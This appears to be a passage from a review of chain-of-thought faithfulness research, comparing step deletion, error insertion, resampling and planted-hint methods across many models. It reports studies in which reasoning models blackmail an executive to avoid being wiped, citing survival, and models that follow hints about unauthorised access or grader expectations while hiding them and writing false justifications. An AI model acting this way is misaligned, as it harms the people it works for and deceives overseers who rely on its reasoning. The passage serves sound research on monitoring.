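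| | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Wrong statements | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Each row rises from left to right, so difficulty matters for both types of edit. The type of edit also matters on the hard task, where the gap between the rows is 46 points. On two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, changed numbers propagated slightly less than wrong statements did, probably because those tasks don't depend on arithmetic.

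Jia and Mu also fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the model explained, and type of edit for 0.8%. This split probably overstates the role of difficulty. They gave multistep arithmetic its own level at the top of the difficulty scale, and the only edits at that level were changed numbers, so the large effect of edit type on this task counted as difficulty. Merging that level with the rest of BIG-Bench Hard lowers the figure only to 97.1%, but then the high rate on arithmetic is averaged with low rates on other tasks.

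Comparisons that use the same edits are better evidence. Each of five kinds of wrong statement propagated 13 to 24 percentage points more often on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU. Within MMLU, where every question has four options, propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

Even this may partly measure how readily the model follows a confident suggestion, rather than whether it uses the reasoning. On MMLU, sentences that confidently asserted a wrong option propagated 31.0% of the time, compared with 8.5% for sentences that denied a factual premise. The first kind works much like Garcia's wrong answer line. A model that is unsure of the answer may follow such a suggestion wherever it appears, and it will be unsure more often on hard questions.

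### How far the labels can be trusted

Jia and Mu used the language model Claude Haiku to judge many of the continuations. When they rejudged all 15,336 correct continuations with four different prompts, the share labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Continuations are difficult to label when the model uses the right value without mentioning the wrong one. In one example, the changed step gives "not(True)" as true, and the model then calculates with the correct value, false. The original prompt classed this as self-correction, but human annotators called it bypass.

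The rate of error propagation was the same under all four prompts because that label requires a wrong final answer, and the judge reconsidered only continuations with correct final answers.

A check of 500 continuations by two people is more informative. They agreed every time on whether an error had propagated, and their verdict matched the original label in 96% of cases. The labels were least reliable on BIG-Bench Hard, where in 14 of 35 supposed errors the model had answered correctly and the scoring program had misread it. In a small random sample, the rate of error propagation as judged by people was 24% on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K. The tasks keep the same order, but the 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high.

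### Deleting steps from commercial models' answers

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 commercial and open models by deleting one sentence at a time. This needs only ordinary access to a model, at a cost of one or two dollars per model and task. They define two quantities for a chain:

- Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer.
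- Sufficiency is the share of steps that give the original answer when shown alone.

They combine them into one score:

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If a chain has six steps, two of which change the answer when removed individually and one of which recovers it on its own, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or 0.28. Both factors are based on single steps, whereas the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency defined earlier compare having a chain with having none.

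The table shows some of their results on film reviews, which the model had to call positive or negative, and on GSM8K.

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | GSM8K: necessity | GSM8K: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
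| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |

The resulting scores are about 0.86 for o4-mini on both tasks and below 0.02 for GPT-5.4.

Basu and Chakraborty then compare accuracy with and without a chain, and propose three modes. In "genuine reasoning", the chain raises accuracy by more than 20 points and necessity is above 20%. In "scaffolding", the chain also raises accuracy by more than 20 points, but single steps rarely matter. Their main example is Kimi-K2.5 on GSM8K, where the chain raises accuracy by 94 points and necessity is 1%. In "decoration", neither the chain nor its steps make much difference.

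Basu and Chakraborty attribute genuine reasoning to reinforcement learning, mainly because o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models score much higher than the others. Their example of a model that writes long reasoning without such training is Grok-4's reasoning mode. But its developer, xAI, has not disclosed how it trained the model, and Basu and Chakraborty classify it by its behaviour, which makes that part of their argument circular.

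### Reworking the problem from the question

After deleting a step, Basu and Chakraborty put the remaining steps and the original review into a new prompt and ask for the answer. One review reads "very, very slow", and GPT-5.4 hardly needs any steps to call that negative. Its necessity of 0.1% shows that it can answer without any one step when it can reread the review, but does not show how it reached its answer the first time. The sufficiency test has the same problem, because its prompt includes the review while telling the model to rely on only one step.

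Redundant reasoning could explain low necessity, because a single spare route to the answer is enough to bring necessity down to zero. Rereading the review is one such route, and a simple case of the backup-route problem. Basu and Chakraborty argue against this explanation. They say that if a model has k independent routes to the answer, necessity can be at most 1/k, so a necessity of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes, which they consider absurd. But under that bound, a necessity of 0.1% implies *at most* 1,000 routes.

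The results for o4-mini are hard to believe for the opposite reason. It reasons in hidden text before every reply, so an outside experimenter can delete sentences only from the visible reply. When prompted again with the review, o4-mini could reclassify it in hidden reasoning, so deleting a visible sentence should hardly matter. Yet deletions changed the answer 88% of the time, and reordering the sentences changed it 91% of the time. When shown the review and only one sentence, o4-mini gave its original answer in 1.6% of cases, while random guessing between two options would match it about 50% of the time.

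More likely, many replies contained no readable answer, perhaps because hidden reasoning used up the token limit, and each of these counted as a change. Scoring errors can have effects this large. An early version of Basu and Chakraborty's program misread Claude Opus's answers on a news classification task, and correcting the error lowered necessity from 73% to 3.5%. Kimi-K2.5's very large gain from reasoning looks doubtful for a similar reason. When asked for a one-word answer to the film reviews, it scored between 0 and 3%, far below chance. The contrast between o4-mini and GPT-5.4 is therefore weak evidence about how either model uses its reasoning.

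Another of their experiments is more useful because it varies the question within each model. In three models, necessity was 3 to 18% for reviews with a single cue and 28 to 35% for reviews with conflicting cues, such as bad acting but a beautiful story. Steps seem to matter more when the question doesn't clearly point to one answer, which fits Jia and Mu's results on difficulty.

Jia and Mu say that their method avoids the rework problem because the model continues the same text instead of answering a new prompt. This probably helps, but the model can still see the question. In the apples example, it can recover only by looking back at the number in the question. The 94.5% bypass rate on GSM8K may therefore show mainly that the problems are easy to redo.

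To check for this, Garcia proposes measuring accuracy on the question alone before corrupting anything. If the model does as well without the chain, an answer that survives corruption doesn't show whether the model used the chain. The check requires forcing the model to answer, for the same reasons as any no-chain baseline.

### Inserting a whole flawed argument

Other experiments insert an argument at the start of the model's reasoning. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for each of 7,186 problems in seven areas, from code to legal decisions. Twelve open reasoning models then continued from it as if it were their own. Han and colleagues count a model as faithful on a problem if it meets two conditions:

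- Stance consistency: the reasoning, any explanation and the answer all support the same conclusion, or the text explains why it changes course. This must hold both with and without the inserted argument.
- Causal influence: with the inserted argument, either the model's own reasoning or its answer supports a different conclusion from before.

The test uses only cases where the inserted argument contradicts the model's original conclusion. By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Scores ranged from 73% for Qwen3-32B to 26% for Magistral-Small and were lowest on code and mathematics.

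Suppose the inserted text in Alice's problem is an argument that evil people are always cheerful, so Alice is not sad. A model counts as faithful if it accepts this in its reasoning and answers "no". If it accepts the argument but answers "yes" without explanation, it fails on consistency, which seems right. But a model that writes "that contradicts the second rule, so she is sad" also fails. Its reasoning and answer support the same conclusion as before, so the formula treats the inserted argument as having no causal influence. The model therefore fails for openly and correctly rejecting a bad argument.

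Han and colleagues found that adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered the score from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. They suggest that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers without rewarding coherent reasoning. It could also have lowered the score by making the models better at rejecting flawed arguments. Inconsistency was the most common failure across the twelve models, which favours their explanation, but the overall score can't distinguish between the two explanations.

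Basu and Chakraborty report that reinforcement learning has the opposite effect. *RFEval* has the better design for studying the effect of training, because it holds the underlying model roughly constant and can edit the full reasoning.

### Thought injection

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, used 50 questions that have no single correct answer but for which the models almost always include a particular item. For example, when asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, the models almost always include Einstein. At the start of the reasoning, the researchers inserted a sentence about leaving that item out, with either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups have misused Einstein's name). The table shows how often the item still appeared.

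| Model | No insertion | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

This is strong evidence that text in the reasoning section can steer the output, even in a large model. The effect is probably close to the maximum, because the inserted sentence states outright what to leave out, and a subjective list has no correct answer that the model could check that sentence against.

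Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left the item out. The extreme reason appeared in 1 to 18% of replies and the plausible one in 14 to 71%, depending on the model. The other replies gave unrelated reasons, such as a preference for a range of scientific fields. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be somewhat too low, because Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the question after every insertion, even when the item stayed on the list. Still, a model's later explanation of its answer can clearly omit a written reason that changed the answer.

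### Recovery from inserted errors

On problems with a correct answer, reasoning models are much harder to mislead. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted the chains of thought of nine open reasoning models at five points. In some runs they inserted wrong steps, invented facts, unrelated reasoning, random characters or Wikipedia text. In others they inserted a correct step from another model or paraphrased the chain so far. Each model then continued every altered chain eight times.

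In most conditions, the models still answered nearly all problems correctly more than half the time. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. After a Wikipedia passage about slavery was inserted, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to the problem. Recovery usually made the chain longer. QwQ-32B's chain grew by 16% after a wrong step and by 167% after Wikipedia text.

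The test was fairly easy. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, so most models could probably have started again from the question, and some of the inserted errors may not have been errors. Their published example of a wrong step comes from a problem in which putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times that number. The step equates 500 plus the original number with 12 less than nine times the original, which correctly restates the problem.

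They also altered chains 30% of the way through and had a different model finish them. QwQ-32B solved 97% of problems when it continued the 1.5-billion-parameter model's chain and 99% when it continued its own. The small model solved 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's chain and 65% when it continued its own. The ability of the model that finished the chain therefore mattered far more than the quality of the first 30%.

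The only reasoning model Jia and Mu tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, also propagated few errors (5.1% on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard). They attribute this to its training, but they changed only steps that the model wrote after its main reasoning section. If that section stayed in the model's context, the model could still read the correct working there.

Von Recum and colleagues argue that expressions of doubt, such as "wait", are central to recovery. Doubt rose sharply after most insertions and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing instead removed hesitant wording, lowering the share of doubtful sentences from 15% to about 8%, and caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues had found almost no loss from paraphrasing in a model without this kind of training. The newer loss may occur simply because a more confident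 tone leads a model to check less, so explaining it doesn't require information hidden in the original wording.

The evidence that doubt itself causes recovery is mixed. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after unrelated reasoning near the start of the chain raised the recovery measure by 20.5 points. Adding it after a wrong step raised the measure by less than one point, but recovery was already so common in that case that there was little room for improvement.

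### Whether recovery counts against causal support

Jia and Mu hold that if a model recovers the correct answer after an experimenter changes a step, the written chain did not determine that answer. This is reasonable for the changed step but too strong for the whole chain, because a model that corrects itself writes new steps, and its answer may depend entirely on those.

Zhou and colleagues planted errors in a small model's written reasoning, and their results suggest that such reasoning often helps produce the answer. The model usually recovered if it could keep writing, but not if it had to answer at once. Recovery of this kind is evidence that the written reasoning causally supports the answer, even though the final answer matches the original, because the model needed the extra text to get it right.

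In silent recovery, by contrast, the model corrects an error without saying so. Barez and colleagues describe a chain that gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13. They point out that the answer may still depend on the faulty step, because that step sets up the calculation that follows. But the 13 can't have come from the written 16. The model must have taken it from the question or from computation it did not write down, so the chain would mislead a reader about where the number came from. Silent recovery is therefore evidence that the model did not use the written value in that run, though it may still rely on written values when they are correct.

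Models react to unfamiliar text as well as to errors. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a correct step written by another model, one reasoning model wrote "Wait" and checked the step before accepting it. Part of any recovery rate may therefore be a reaction to unfamiliar text. An on-policy edit, which the model could plausibly have written itself, would be a fairer test.

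## Regenerating the reasoning from a chosen sentence

In resampling, the experimenter keeps the chain up to a chosen sentence, deletes the rest, and has the model write a new ending many times. Every replacement is on-policy, because the model wrote it at that point in its own reasoning.

### One chain is one draw

A model picks each token partly at random, so it can write a different chain each time it gets the same question. On Alice's problem, some chains might start from the facts, others might work backwards from the rule about sadness, and a few might end in "no". Truncation and corruption usually start from just one of these chains. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain is not enough to establish what causes what. A sentence makes some continuations more likely and others less likely, but a single chain shows only one continuation.

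Nobody can list every possible continuation, but an experimenter can sample them:

1. Keep the question and every sentence before sentence i.
2. Have the model continue from there many times, and record the final answers. Each continuation is called a rollout.
3. Do the same with sentence i kept in place.
4. Compare the two sets of answers.

The rollouts from step 3 also serve as step 2 for the next sentence, so each sentence needs only one new batch. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) uses 16 rollouts at each point and puts unreadable answers in a separate category, so a failure to answer isn't counted as a different answer.

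Unlike truncation, resampling lets the model finish its reasoning. A sentence that starts a useful calculation can therefore be counted as important, even if the result comes much later.

### Comparing the answers

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compare the answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

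KL = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

Here P(a) is the share of rollouts that end in answer a without the sentence, Q(a) is the share with it, and the sum runs over all answers. Suppose that 60% of rollouts on Alice's problem end in "yes" without a certain sentence and 90% with it. Then

KL = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31

If the sentence made no difference, the result would be zero. The measure ignores direction, so a sentence that lowered "yes" from 40% to 10% would also score 0.31. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) prefer the change in the probability of reaching the chain's original answer. They call this the sentence's advantage, and in the example it is +0.30. They also point out that KL can rise when probability merely moves between irrelevant answers.

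If the model replaces "Alice is smart, so she is evil" with "Since Alice is smart, she must be evil", the comparison is weak evidence of whether the idea matters. Bogdan and colleagues therefore filter the rollouts generated without the original sentence, keeping only those whose first new sentence has a different meaning. They convert both sentences to lists of numbers with a small language model and require a similarity below 0.8, the median in their data. They call the resulting KL score counterfactual importance.

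### Planning and calculation

Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, generating 100 rollouts per sentence. From 1,000 competition mathematics problems, they chose ten that the model solved 25 to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each problem. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

Scoring the same sentences by forced answers gave a different ranking from resampling. Calculations scored highest with forced answers. With resampling, sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking, scored highest, while calculations and recalled facts scored lower. The pattern was similar in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same ten problems.

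In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first works toward an answer of 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. In sentence 13, the model switches to converting the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share of correct rollouts rises sharply. Forcing an answer at that point does not reveal the sentence's effect, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

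The evidence from other models is more mixed. Du and colleagues ran 50 rollouts per step on small Qwen3 models, and counted a step as consequential if they could be confident that it changed the probability of the original answer by more than 0.1. Only about 2% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's steps qualified with reasoning mode off, and even fewer with it on. In that model's correct chains with reasoning mode on, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were among the steps most often consequential. This supports the finding that expressions of uncertainty matter, but not the finding that calculations matter little. The difference may be because a very small model makes more mistakes in its calculations, so more depends on getting each one right.

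Important steps are also hard to recognise by reading them. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability of its final answer rose from 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues trained language models to find important steps from the text. These models reached about half of the best achievable score on chains with wrong answers, but only 10 to 20% of it on chains with correct answers.

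### What a low score means

A calculation can score low because the model doesn't use it, or because the model would produce the same calculation again when regenerating. Once the plan is to count the fours in the units place, the count is almost fixed. Regenerating it usually gives the same number, so the answer stays the same even if the model takes its answer directly from that number.

Du and colleagues accept this consequence. In their example, a strong model evaluates a logical expression and reaches the right answer from any point in its chain, so every step has an advantage of zero, including steps the answer depends on. The same would be true of a model that always writes the valid proof for Alice's problem. Resampling measures how much a step changed what was likely to happen, not whether the model used the step.

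With reasoning mode on, the share of chains that were already likely to end correctly at the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues infer that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins", but the model may still need to write every line of its reasoning to reach the answer. Each rollout from the first step includes all the reasoning still to come, so a high value there shows that the model reliably reasons its way to the right answer.

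A sentence's measured effect also depends on how far accuracy can still rise or fall. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) used 20 rollouts per sentence on conversations in which a user suggests a wrong answer to a science question. In an 8-billion-parameter model, 87% of the chains that gave in to the user contained a sentence that changed accuracy by at least 50 points, compared with 13% of the chains that resisted. Duszenko concludes that correct reasoning is spread over many steps. However, the model could already answer these questions without the user's pressure. If its chance of being right starts at 80%, a sentence can lower that by 50 points but can't raise it by 50 unless something else has lowered it first.

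### Removed ideas that come back

After a sentence is replaced, the model may write the same idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore search each new continuation for the sentence that most closely matches the deleted one. If it repeats the idea, they resample from that point and search again. The idea's resilience is the number of rounds in which it reappears. They then compute the KL score using only rollouts in which the idea never reappears, a measure they call counterfactual++ importance.

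Macar and colleagues used this method to study stated motives. In their test scenario, a model called Alex handles a company's email. The emails show that an executive is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. They collected 20 chains of thought leading to blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and ran 100 rollouts per sentence.

Many of the chains contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." These were the easiest to eliminate and usually disappeared after one to four rounds. Removing them completely had almost no effect on the decision, with KL scores of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher. Under the simpler counterfactual measure, all types of sentence had looked about equally important.

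The high score for plans comes partly from selecting rollouts by what they leave out. A rollout that never again mentions threatening the executive is unlikely to end in a threat. This selection can't easily explain the low score for survival, which is therefore more informative. Inserting declarations about survival also hardly changed the rate of blackmail.

Even so, the result applies only to the sentences in the chain. The model still read about the wipe in the emails and had instructions to consider what its situation meant for its goals, so a concern for survival could influence the decision without appearing in the chain. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and do not claim that it settles whether self-preservation plays a role.

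### Handwritten, borrowed and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues also tested whether the source of an edit matters. They inserted sentences into reasoning chains about blackmail and whistleblowing, including sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Some were handwritten, and others came from a different model or from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy version, they had the model generate many candidate sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

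The off-policy sentences, whether handwritten or borrowed, changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. Resampled sentences changed them much more, and some eliminated the behaviour. The table shows how often the model continued as if the sentence were not there, judged from the text immediately around it. The last column comes from a similar test on mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
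|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the two decision scenarios, the model ignored resampled sentences least often. On mathematics it ignored them most often, and handwritten sentences least.

The handwritten and resampled sentences also differed in content. One handwritten example is "Actually, I'm not sure about this." A resampled example, "However, that's speculative", follows a specific idea about who might have the executive's passcode. Resampled sentences fit the preceding text better, so part of their advantage may come from relevance.

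*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four large open models and found little sign that models discount off-policy text because they notice tampering. Even when a prompt warned the models that their chain might have been altered, they generally detected changes only slightly more often than chance. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they could often find it (43 to 90% of the time on one set of exam questions), but they almost never located a paraphrased or deleted step. A sentence that doesn't fit can still affect the reasoning without the model reporting it. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) found evidence on simple addition that changing a number in the chain can itself change how the model reaches its answer.

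When a model is making a judgement or a decision, an unchanged answer after a handwritten corruption is weak evidence that the model didn't use its reasoning, because it may just have ignored an awkward sentence. Most corruption studies use mathematics or exam questions, however, and the mathematics column gives no reason to think that models routinely ignore handwritten text on mathematics problems. That result may not carry over to corruption tests, because Macar and colleagues inserted remarks such as doubts, whereas corruption tests insert false steps that a model can check and reject.

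### AttriCoT, a cheaper method

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid generating new text altogether. Their method, AttriCoT, works on one finished chain:

1. Split the question, chain and answer into units, such as sentences.
2. Remove one unit and run the remaining text through the model, without having it write anything.
3. Record how the log probability of each later unit changes, averaged over its tokens.
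4. Repeat for every unit, and fit a linear model in which the presence of each earlier unit adds to or subtracts from the log probability of a later one.

If removing "Alice is smart, so she is evil" lowers the average log probability of the next sentence from −0.2 to −0.9, the basic version gives that sentence a score of 0.7 for its influence on the next one. Scoring every pair of units in a 150-unit text takes about 150 passes through the model.

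Unlike resampling, AttriCoT holds the later text fixed, so it measures only a sentence's direct effect on a later one. A planning sentence might get little credit for the final answer because the calculation it led to is still in the text. The answer may also seem to depend mostly on the line that states it, much as in Garcia's corruption tests.

Wei and colleagues evaluated the scores on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five sets of questions. For each later unit, they removed up to 20% of the earlier units, choosing those that a method ranked as most important, and measured how far the later unit's log probability fell. A larger total fall means a better ranking. They compared AttriCoT with language models asked to rank the units, and with another technique from *Thought Anchors*, which hides one sentence from all later ones and measures how the model's predictions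 change.

AttriCoT did better than both in every case except Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, where the hiding technique was slightly ahead. On GSM8K, it beat the better version of the hiding technique by 3 to 19%. But the test favours AttriCoT because it measures the fall in log probability when units are missing, which is also what AttriCoT estimates.

The evaluation also leaves out resampling, so it can't show whether AttriCoT finds the sentences that change the course of the reasoning. In Bogdan and colleagues' data, the hiding technique agreed only weakly with resampling (average correlation 0.20). A LessWrong post on legal reasoning, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, found little overlap between importance measures, although it used different models for different measures.

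### Costs and limits

At 100 rollouts per sentence, a chain of 144 sentences requires over 14,000 continuations. If each is about half as long as the original chain, one chain takes roughly 30 million tokens to analyse. This is why the studies analyse few chains or small models. Du and colleagues left out chains of more than 600 steps, which excluded 19% of the responses with reasoning mode on. The model may well have struggled most in those chains.

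Using fewer rollouts takes less compute but makes the estimates less precise. Near 50%, a share estimated from 100 rollouts has a standard error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for 16 rollouts. The similarity filter reduces precision further by discarding rollouts whose regenerated sentence repeats the original idea. If it discards 95 of 100, only five remain for the comparison, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores based on fewer than ten are unreliable. This problem affects predictable sentences most, including many routine calculations.

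Researchers also have to choose the cut-off for similarity, and the median of one dataset has no special meaning in another. A measure of general similarity may also treat "Alice is sad" and "Alice is not sad" as close matches, even though the answer depends on the difference.

Resampling requires a model that accepts a partial chain and continues it. Napa and colleagues note that the interfaces of leading commercial models do not allow this. AttriCoT needs no new continuations, but it needs the full reasoning text and each token's probability. Both methods therefore work mainly on open-weight models, and most of the results so far come from small ones.

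## Changing the question to expose influences the reasoning leaves out

Truncation, corruption and resampling alter the chain, so they can test only influences that the model wrote down. To find an influence that the chain leaves out, researchers change the question instead and let the model write its own chain. They need access to that chain but not to the model's internals.

### Planting a hint

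1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain mentions the hint.

The result is a mention rate, the share of switched answers whose chain mentions the hint. Most of the studies call this a faithfulness rate. In Alice's problem, the hint might be that a logic professor thinks the answer is "no". If the model switches to "no" and writes only that nothing proves Alice is evil, its chain is invalid and doesn't show why the answer changed.

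Some switches happen by chance. Counting them lowers the mention rate unfairly, because the chain shouldn't be expected to mention a hint that had no effect.

As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. Some of their hints were patterns in the worked examples, such as the position of the right answer, and others attributed an answer to an authority. The hints systematically shifted answers on BIG-Bench Hard, but the models' chains of thought did not mention them. Reasoning models later did better. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

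### Anthropic's test of two reasoning models

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported lower rates. Averaged over all types of hint, Anthropic's own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For more troubling hints, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to be brief.

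Anthropic then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding it only for correct results, expecting that a model that relies more on its written reasoning would reveal more in it. The mention rate rose at first, by 63% in relative terms on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, but levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively.

In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in over half of the test environments it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of its chains of thought. It often wrote justifications for the wrong answer as if the evidence supported it.

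Anthropic cautions that these multiple-choice questions may have been too easy to require written reasoning. If a model has to work through a hint in writing to use it, leaving the hint out of its reasoning may be much harder.

### Twelve open-weight models

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. The five hints that added text moved the answer to the hinted option 10,276 times, in about a third of the runs. The sixth, which only reordered the options, rarely had an effect.

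Mention rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was a poor predictor of the rate. Two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

These rates come from a single judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4. Young also used a two-stage method that searched the chain for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

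| What the hint says | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata tags list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

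Young concludes from the middle column that models are least open about social pressure and most open about breaking rules. The last column doesn't support this, because the professor hint has the highest rate there. The two methods probably differ so much on this hint because they count different things. The phrase search counts any chain that mentions what the professor believes, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the answer depended on it. The search would count a chain that mentions the professor but argues for the option on other grounds, while Claude Sonnet 4 might well reject it.

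In a companion paper, Young (2026) argues that a single mention rate is not an objective property of a model. Over all 10,276 cases, the rate was 74.4% with phrase search alone, 82.6% with the two-stage method and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4. The method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh of twelve with Claude Sonnet 4 and first with the two-stage method.

Such figures can vary widely between studies, even for the same model. For DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic reported a rate of 39%, Chua and Evans 59% and Young 74.8%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement all contributed. The definition alone could explain much of the difference, since the two-stage method gave 94.8% on the same chains.

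Young also searched the chains and final answers separately for keywords. About 87.5% of chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that a final answer summarises the case for an option and leaves out most of the chain, including the hint. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

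### Hints in newer models

*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a 2026 post, reports on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. When a hint required computation, they chose the hinted answer about as often as they would have without it. How easily a model followed hints did not predict how often it concealed them. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but ranked near the middle in how often it concealed them, while GPT-5.5 concealed them most often but was only moderately likely to follow them.

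How often a model discloses a hint's influence also depends on where the hint appears. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) gave 15 models cues about a preference, either in the user's message or in text returned by a tool. The chain had to state the decision to tailor the answer to the preference, a stricter standard than mentioning the cue. In 12 of the 15 models, chains met this standard more often when the user only implied the preference than when a tool's output stated it explicitly. The exceptions were both gpt-oss models and Gemma 4-E4B. Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, so they may overestimate how much a model discloses when it works as an agent and reads most of its information from tools.

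### Reversed questions

A planted hint tests only an influence that the experimenter already has in mind. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, planted nothing. They asked questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?", where exactly one answer should be "yes". Their 4,834 pairs compared dates, lengths, areas and locations, and each model answered every question ten times. They flagged a pair if it met three conditions:

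- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that kind, the model's answers leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- The correct answer to the question it did worse on went against that lean.

The hidden influence is the model's lean toward one answer. In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash first had to say whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. With the places swapped, the same reasoning should lead to "yes", but the model answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those attempts, it argued that places so far apart can't meaningfully be south of each other.

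| Developer | Share of pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini 13.49%, ChatGPT-4o 0.49%, GPT-4o (August 2024) 0.37% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku 7.42%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.84%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 0.45%; Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode 0.04% (short limit) and 0.25% (long limit) |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro 6.54%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.17%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.14% |
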